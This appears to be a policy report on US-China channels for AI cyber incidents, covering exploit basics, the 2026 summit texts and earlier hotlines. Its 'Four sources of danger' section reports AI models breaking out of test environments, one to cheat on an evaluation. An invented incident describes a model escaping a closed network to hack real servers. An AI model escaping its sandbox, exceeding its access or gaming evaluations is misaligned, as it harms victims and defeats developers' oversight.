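# Shared infrastructure for US-China agreements on cyber risk from advanced AI

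## What two rival states would need to share, and why

Shared infrastructure for AI cyber risk means the offices, communication lines and technical tools through which two governments can warn each other of attacks and accidents that involve advanced AI. The United States and China are the obvious pair because their companies build most of the world's frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time). Some of these models are now cyber-capable, meaning they can find errors in software, write working attacks or run break-ins with little human help. Hospitals, banks and power companies in both countries depend on software that such a model could attack, whoever was running it. The two presidents agreed at a September 2026 summit to establish a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*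 (2026). What the channel should carry depends on how computer attacks work and which events the two governments have to tell apart.

### How a flaw becomes an intrusion

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is an error that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not allow. For example, a program might reserve memory for a 64-character name but never check the length of the input. A longer name then spills into adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. An accidental overflow merely crashes the program. To do more, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw. In this case, the exploit is an input built so precisely that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate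 skills, and an attack needs both.

To turn a working exploit into an intrusion, an attacker has to find a machine that runs the faulty program, reach it, and then usually move on to other machines, collecting passwords and avoiding alarms along the way. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay by a co-author of the Epoch AI analysis, distinguishes offline work from online work. Attackers can build an exploit offline, on their own copy of the software, where nobody sees them. An intrusion happens inside a live network and leaves traces there, so it is usually the first thing a victim could report.

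Time matters because software flaws are slow to repair. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. People who find one and want it fixed normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish only when a fix, or patch, is ready. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out that attackers can then find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. They call the period between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap, during which users remain exposed.

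Attackers are winning that race on average. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts the time between disclosure and exploitation at days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days in the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which means that attackers often struck before a patch existed. Defenders take weeks to repair a flaw, and Verizon's 2026 breach survey found that this time had grown by 11 days in a year. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives this as a rise in the mean from 32 days to 43, while Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* treats it as a median. Companies test patches before installing them because a bad one can crash their systems. Many fixes also require downtime, and some industrial devices cannot take updates at all.

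Labour was the main limit on attackers. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* compares about 4,000 new flaws rated critical in 2025 with about 240 additions that year to the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws under active attack. The essay attributes most of that seventeenfold gap to attackers' shortage of time. A cyber-capable model removes much of that shortage. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned new patches into exploits in hours instead of weeks, at roughly $2,000 for each Windows exploit. The test covered one stage of the work, and SecurityWeek carried the caution that a real campaign has others, such as finding targets. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches; most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. But that judgement predates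 Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects more models that can break into weakly defended systems.

### Four sources of danger

An engineer who finds an unknown intruder in a network may be seeing any of several kinds of event, which can look the same for hours. They differ in who has the facts that would explain the event and whether that party wants to share them.

**A state using a model on purpose.** The government that knows who is responsible has a strong reason to hide it. Espionage also takes longer to detect. In Mandiant's cases, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, compared with 122 days for espionage. The victim can ask the other government whether it is responsible, but that government can simply deny it, and the victim has no easy way to check. Information about intentions is more useful before an incident than during one. For instance, each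 government could say which targets it would consider it an act of war to attack, or both could agree on targets to leave alone.

The two governments' interests overlap most when criminals use an AI model, because both are potential victims. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection by US and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries exchange the kinds of activity they have seen, sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, and the likely people or groups behind them. Chan also warns that such a group could disguise an attack on one country as the work of another. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, accepts the proposals but doubts that state and non-state actors can be separated so clearly, because companies, researchers and individual developers often fall between the two. A request for help against a criminal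 group may therefore involve someone the other government would rather protect.

**An AI agent exceeding its instructions.** An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous agent had carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). No one ordered these attacks. Useful facts to share include when the run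 began, which addresses the agent contacted, what passwords it took and whether anyone has stopped it. The developer holds these facts, and its government may know no more than the victim does.

A state could mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack. In 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. This happened in peacetime, and people quickly worked out the cause. If a government's banks or airports failed in the same way during a military crisis, it might read the failure as the start of an attack. The remedy, which is the easiest of all to provide, is a technical explanation from the software's maker and confirmation that the same fault has hit the other side too.

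### What the two sides could exchange

The items below run roughly from least to most sensitive, though there are exceptions. For example, an alert about a military network could easily reveal more than a test result for a model already on sale.

| What passes | What the receiver gains | What the sender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | A known office to call, at any hour | Almost nothing |
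| Incident alerts | Earlier defence, and perhaps an explanation | An admission of failure, and clues to what it can detect |
| Test methods | A way to measure its own models on the same scale | Hints about which attacks its testers fear |
| Test results | An estimate of what the other side's models can do | A picture of its own strengths and gaps |
| Software flaws | The chance to repair its own systems | A possible weapon against anyone who has not yet patched |
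| Access to models | A tool for finding its own flaws | The capability itself |

Specialists disagree about how far up this list the two governments can go. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, focus on test methods. They want government experts to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities before release, with no bargaining and no binding commitments. They would leave access to US models off the agenda, calling it "politically radioactive", a phrase from the analyst Paul Triolo. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. In July they also thought the next round of talks could not deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, though they allowed for a promise to make contact in an emergency. Chan wanted emergency channels from the start. The September agreement moved towards Chan's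 position, at least on paper.

Open-weight models and distillation complicate the upper rungs. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open-weight. If criminals run such a model on their own machines, no company has a log of the attack to share. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes even supervised access risky for the lender, because a borrower who can ask a model enough questions can use the answers to build a partial copy.

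### Institutions, channels and technical tools

Institutions are bodies with the staff and authority to judge an event, decide what information to release and act on what they receive. Examples include ministries, government testing centres and computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle security incidents for a country or organisation. Channels are the routes between institutions, such as a telephone line, a secure mailbox or a regular meeting. Each channel needs a point of contact at both ends, a named office or officer who must receive and answer messages. Technical tools let one side check the other's claims without seeing all the information behind them. One example is a short code computed from a document. If one side shares the code now and the document later, the other can check that the document has not changed.

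A channel is the easiest of these to announce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a staged plan in which secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, and advance notice of large training runs, come well before a formal agreement with permanent bodies. Starting with what rivals can accept makes sense, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the two leaders' backing produces "a channel rather than a process". Many other countries have similar gaps. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

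Diplomats also distinguish Track 1, official talks between governments, from Track 2, unofficial talks between experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits such talks with helping to prepare the first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 participants can try out ideas that officials cannot yet raise, but they cannot commit a government to anything or respond on its behalf in an emergency.

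### An invented incident

Suppose that at 02:00 Beijing time, staff at a Chinese cloud provider notice an intruder with administrator rights on servers holding customer data. The intruder is copying passwords and issuing commands faster than a person could type them. When one method fails, the intruder tries another within seconds. The traffic comes from rented machines in a third country.

An AI company in California is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model's instructions limit it to practice targets on a closed network. It has escaped through a flaw in the test system and, unnoticed by the company, is now breaking into real machines, including the Chinese provider's.

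In the first hour the provider knows which machines the intruder has touched, which commands it used and where the traffic last came from. The Chinese government knows only as much of this as the provider has passed on. The speed suggests an AI agent, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang could be running it. Officials in Beijing do not know who is behind the intrusion, what it is for or whether other companies are also under attack. At 02:00 no one can say whether the intrusion meets Qiao and colleagues' definition of an "AI incident", which is an event in which an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure or property loss.

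It is early afternoon in Washington, and the US government does not know about the operation. If Beijing calls, officials can ask their own military and intelligence agencies whether the operation is theirs. That takes time because the agencies keep operations secret from one another, and Beijing will be unable to tell whether a denial is true. The test logs of a private company contain the evidence that would settle the matter, but neither government has thought to ask the company. Even if its engineers spot the strange traffic by lunchtime, they may not know whose servers are at the other end, and its lawyers may want a say before anyone calls the authorities. Meanwhile, the provider has to decide whether to cut its connections abroad, and Beijing has to decide whether to treat the night's events as an attack by the United States.

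Evidence on how to shorten those hours comes from several fields. Official texts record what the two governments have promised, and the history of older hotlines and cyber agreements suggests which promises last. Incident records show who noticed what, and when. Design studies propose triggers and message formats for an alert, disclosure law determines what companies in each country must tell their governments, and capability tests measure what the models can do. Cryptographers and chip designers have worked on ways to check a claim without opening the files behind it. Analysts of the two bureaucracies have asked which agencies could staff an exchange, and each side's past conduct in cyberspace affects whether the other would believe its messages.

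## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed on AI since 2024

The main public evidence of what the United States and China have agreed about AI is in fact sheets and readouts, the short summaries that each government usually writes for its own purposes after a summit. It helps to compare the two versions, because a government can back away more easily from an official's remark in a speech than from a sentence that both governments published. The two accounts of the first promise differed. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, the White House reported that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that the Chinese statement was vaguer. It listed AI alongside counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the governments should cooperate, through existing channels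 or new ones.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. Washington said afterwards it had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments also had different ideas of what the meeting was for, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance. Chinese officials saw the talks more as one part of a steadier relationship, somewhat like the climate talks of earlier years.

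Accounts of who attended differ. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. The Asia Society says that both sides relied on generalists. Geopolitechs describes delegations that don't quite fit either account. The American side included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies, while China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission and internet regulator took part in support. The disagreement may be over who counts as an expert. An official who has spent years on AI policy knows far more about the subject than most diplomats, but may never have tested a model for hacking ability. If either the Brookings or the Asia Society account is right, China brought few people who could have discussed such tests in detail.

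Biden and Xi discussed AI again in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the two readouts agree, neither government can easily disown the commitment. But the leaders did not define human control or provide any way to verify it. The commitment also covers only the decision to use the weapons, while a cyber-capable model could do its damage earlier, by breaking into the warning systems and networks that inform that decision.

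Official talks on AI then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings' partner in the unofficial dialogue.

### From Beijing to New York, 2026

AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House described the general aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, and announced that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, was asked about AI at the daily press briefing and said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments.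 As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo's answer covered developing AI and governing it better but did not mention incidents, cyberattacks or a channel.

DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain. In July, after Reuters reported that the two governments were planning talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appeared in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred to focus on narrow areas of shared risk, including technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The scholar also warned that one side could mistake a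 malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is the danger in the hypothetical case of the Chinese cloud provider.

In early September, Washington proposed monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI and creating a system for AI labs to police themselves. Neither idea appeared in the AI passages that the governments published later that month. At the next meeting, the American side focused on warnings.

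That meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes discussion of a communication channel for AI concerns. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave less detail in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published in China Daily, which has three paragraphs on trade and then one sentence on AI, saying only that the teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues".

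Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said on 24 September that He Lifeng and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (焦 and 王, 2026, *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识 双方就人工智能进行首次对话*). Security officials and diplomats had led the American side in 2024, whereas this time the finance and trade teams discussed AI, in an eighth round of talks that was mainly about tariffs. Those teams meet often and have their presidents' attention, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the work on AI as well.

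### The September texts, line by line

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the 25th. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on the 26th, with AI as the seventh of its eight points. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced both AI passages, which compare as follows.

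| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

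Apart from these differences, the sentences are almost identical, so negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the two governments count the New York session as the first. The Chinese-language version, 新华网's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), closely matches the English one, with the next dialogue due "this November".

The name is the most visible difference. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government kept using "AI" in English and the ordinary Chinese word for it. The difference hardly matters while both governments mean the same technology, but it could matter in a technical annex, because researchers normally use "superintelligence"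 for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by a present-day model could argue that no superintelligence was involved.

Neither government defined an "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other. The published commitment is only to establish a channel, with no opening date, though some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

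Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In the meeting on 24 September, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and guard together against misuse of AI. Four days later, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, in the words of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

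Outside the eight numbered points of the Chinese text, the ministry also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how this would relate to the AI channel, and an intrusion into a military network might fall under either. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to keep the relationship stable.

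### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

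The September texts do not mention testing, so the exchange of testing practices is new and based only on Bessent's expectation. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. As reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), published on 凤凰网, the website of the broadcaster Phoenix TV, Xie called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not take up the testing plan.

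Bessent has also said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the invented incident, Washington could send such a warning only after the Californian company had noticed that its model had escaped and told the government. Until then, Beijing would have to use the channel to ask about the incident. Bessent's description does not rule out such questions, but it does not oblige Washington to answer them. As of 17 November, no public statement had named the people who would staff the channel or explained what should follow an alert.

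Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

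Bessent described a firmer result on his return. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). During the interview, he variously applied the rule to "any military decisions", "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation". These versions would have very different effects in cyberspace, where a military might let an AI agent choose its own route through a network and never regard the intrusion as a major operation.

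The Chinese ministry reported that Xi called for human control of AI. This is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it, because Xi's call concerned the technology in general and EconoTimes' summary of the ministry's account mentions no agreement on military decisions. The 2024 nuclear statement is better documented, because both governments published it. Bessent also said in the same interview that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead.

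It is unclear from public accounts whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised. The trade talks are better documented. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agricultural working group would meet soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The reported topics are tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

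### What the texts settle and what they leave blank

A readout is good evidence of what a government was willing to say publicly at the time, but not that a communication line has been connected or that an official would answer it honestly. Omissions are harder to interpret. Beijing may have left the military understanding out of its account because Xi did not agree to it, or because the ministry prefers not to discuss military matters in such summaries.

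Both governments have confirmed that:

- humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (2024);
- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI exists, or will exist, with an exchange due by or in November 2026;
- they will establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

The following rest on American statements:

- both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence";
- the two countries will exchange practices for testing models before release;
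- humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

The public texts leave blank:

- what counts as an incident, and whether a government's own cyber operations could be one;
- who sends and receives an alert, and how quickly;
- whether a victim can use the channel to ask for information, and whether the other side must reply;
- what a government may do with the information it receives;
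- how a company that discovers an incident gets word to the channel.

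## How earlier hotlines and cyber agreements worked

The September texts leave open questions that officials have faced before. Since 1963 the United States has set up emergency lines with Moscow and later with Beijing, and each time officials had to decide who would answer, what justified a message and whether the other side owed a reply. Some of those lines have worked for decades, but Chinese officials have declined to answer others when the Americans most wanted to talk.

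### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. According to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, depended on a telegraph messenger and later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Washington proposed a direct link that December, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It has always carried written messages rather than telephone calls. It first connected two teletype machines, so that each side had time to read a message carefully before answering, and it has carried secure email since 2008.

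Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes how leaders used the hotline. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides, their leaders exchanged twenty messages. Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Washington was also trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin answered that Johnson's information about a halt to the fighting in Syria was wrong, and then threatened military action. Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. But for a few hours the hotline had carried threats that made the crisis worse. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan, and Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over it after the Soviet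 invasion of Afghanistan.

A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, signed alongside a satellite upgrade to the hotline, specified some of the circumstances in which the United States and the Soviet Union would use the line. It also called for notice of activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand. Officials with such a list do not have to decide on the spot whether an event is serious enough to report.

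### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline was for heads of state in an emergency. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for communication below that level, and these opened in April 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre at all hours, sending and receiving inspection notices, data on nuclear forces and advance warning of large exercises. Electrospaces' *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) reports that the centres first used fax machines, with encryption keys delivered on floppy disks. In 1995 encrypted email replaced the faxes, along with a chat channel for coordination between the two staffs.

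Most of this traffic is routine. Handling it regularly shows staff that the equipment works and teaches them what a normal message looks like. But the traffic depends on treaties. After Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, officials told Time that Russian notifications would probably fall below 10% of their 2019 level. No treaty requires messages over an AI channel, so it would have no routine traffic unless the US and China chose to create some.

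### The 2013 cyber measures and the 2016 election

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended these arrangements to computer attacks, to keep either side from misreading a cyber incident. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes three communication links, each at a different level of government.

| Link | What it was to carry | American end | Russian end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between CERTs | Technical signs of malware that seemed to come from the other country | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | Its Russian counterpart |
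| Through the risk reduction centres | Formal questions about serious incidents | State Department | Ministry of Defence |
| Secure voice line | Talks during a crisis that a cyber incident had set off | White House Cybersecurity Coordinator | Deputy Secretary of the Security Council |

Washington had originally proposed the first two, along with an exchange of military papers, according to the Arms Control Association. The Russians wanted the voice line, said Chris Painter, the State Department's senior cyber diplomat at the time, in The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*. The negotiators also disagreed about what cybersecurity meant. The Americans defined it as keeping networks and infrastructure safe from intrusion, while the Russians used a broader definition that included things like monitoring what private citizens say to one another.

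The one well-documented use came just before the 2016 US presidential election. Obama had already raised Russian interference with Putin in person in September, and on 7 October the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning. On 31 October the White House sent another message through the risk reduction centres, using a template the two governments had agreed in advance. Rice told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the message was not meant to escalate matters. Moscow had often complained that Washington did not use the proper channel, and the message removed that excuse.

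Accounts of the reply conflict. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, remembered waiting a couple of days for a request for more information, after which the exchange ended. The Senate committee, which had the State Department's records, counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. Washington sent further technical details, and Moscow denied any connection and said that some of the same activity had hit Russia too. The committee's count is the better evidence because it rests on the messages themselves. Russia's envoy for information security said in The Jakarta Post's *How absurd Russia's cyberattack on US* (2019) that the two countries had used the line more than once, and that Washington had refused a Russian offer to publish the 2016 exchange.

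The line worked technically, delivering a message to the right office and bringing back an answer within days. But the answer was a denial that the Americans did not believe, and the 2013 measures gave neither side a way to test it. One intelligence official also told NBC News that the warning was "muddled", with no clear line and no stated consequences. Electrospaces argued that the channel was poorly suited to a political warning because it was meant for exchanging technical information about intrusions that could look like deliberate attacks. An AI incident channel would need to serve a similar purpose, but there is little public evidence that anyone used the link this way. The Russian envoy described a lively technical dialogue during the Obama years, but Luke Dembosky, who spent nearly three years in Moscow as the US Justice Department's cyber attaché, saw "little-to-no cooperation on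 the day-to-day stuff".

### What Obama and Xi agreed in 2015

The closest precedent for the new channel is the cyber agreement that Obama and Xi announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. It replaced a working group that Beijing had suspended in 2014, after US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets. Each president promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies an advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a similar principle in its own list of results, so there is a record of the commitment from both sides. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes, or breaking into infrastructure to prepare for a conflict, so the Chinese campaigns later known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon would not clearly have broken it.

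The rest of the agreement committed the two governments to give timely responses to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to hold a ministerial-level dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and how well they had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Officials could use a hotline to raise requests that had stalled. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* lists Homeland Security or the Justice Department as the likely American contact for the hotline.

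The first meeting, in December 2015, included the agencies needed for such work. The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists among the participants the Chinese ministries responsible for police, state security, foreign affairs, industry and justice, as well as the internet regulator. The two sides agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon an answer was due. They also planned an exercise, held in April 2016, in which officials would talk through a hypothetical incident.

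The hotline took longer. Officials agreed on its scope and procedures in June 2016 and planned to test it before September, as The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reported. The two governments announced its launch in December 2016, some fifteen months after the presidents' promise and six weeks before Obama left office, in the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). They also proposed to regularly exchange malware samples and the internet addresses of attacking machines, and to tell each other whether the information was useful.

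### Did commercial spying fall?

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a count of network compromises by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The count covers nearly three and a half years from early 2013 and uses records from FireEye's investigations, monitoring service and detection products. FireEye recorded a compromise whenever one of these groups got into a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them on the networks of American organisations. A Reuters story on the study, published by Fortune as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported that compromises had fallen by 90% over two years and that security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its promise.

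It is hard to give the agreement much credit for the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. During that decline, FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, perhaps meant to avoid embarrassment. Break-ins also continued after the agreement, with 13 of the groups getting into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the months up to March 2016, one of them gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Even that was not clearly a breach of the agreement, because navigation software has military as well as commercial uses, and an outsider cannot tell who will end up with the files.

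FireEye preferred other explanations. One was that Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing scattered hacking units under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for private gain. The anti-corruption campaign had begun earlier, but the largest step, a new military branch that included cyber operations, came on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline. American pressure fits the dates better. Prosecutors charged the five officers in May 2014, almost exactly when the decline began. Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks in April 2015, and by that September newspapers were reporting that he was about to use them against Chinese companies.

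Intrusions may also have fallen less than FireEye's count did, because the company could count only those it detected, mostly among its own customers. One group replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014, and FireEye described the remaining threat as less voluminous but "more focused, calculated". If other groups had also become harder to detect, the count would have dropped even if they were stealing as much as before. Some groups may have changed targets. NDTV's fuller version of the Reuters story, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, cites a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky who described a burst of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

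So the agreement probably did not cause most of the decline, though it may have helped to prolong it. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the threat of sanctions, which may have persuaded Beijing to sign.

The December 2016 meeting recommended a fourth round for 2017, but the Trump administration instead moved the subject into a new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met only once, in October 2017. Both governments said there that they would keep the 2015 commitments. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking on behalf of the Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused Beijing of breaking its commitments. Neither government formally withdrew, but the end of the meetings removed the only regular occasion for checking whether the two sides were answering requests.

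A United Nations directory addresses one part of that problem by helping governments keep track of whom to call. It opened in May 2024 after several years of negotiation, and governments can choose to list a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. The UN's disarmament office sends test messages to see who replies. However, a lack of contact details has seldom been the difficulty between Washington and Beijing.

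### Calls that Beijing did not take

The two countries have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and a line between their defence ministries since 2008. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, go through what happened when Americans tried to reach China in a crisis:

- In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days.
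- In 2001, after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in the air, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
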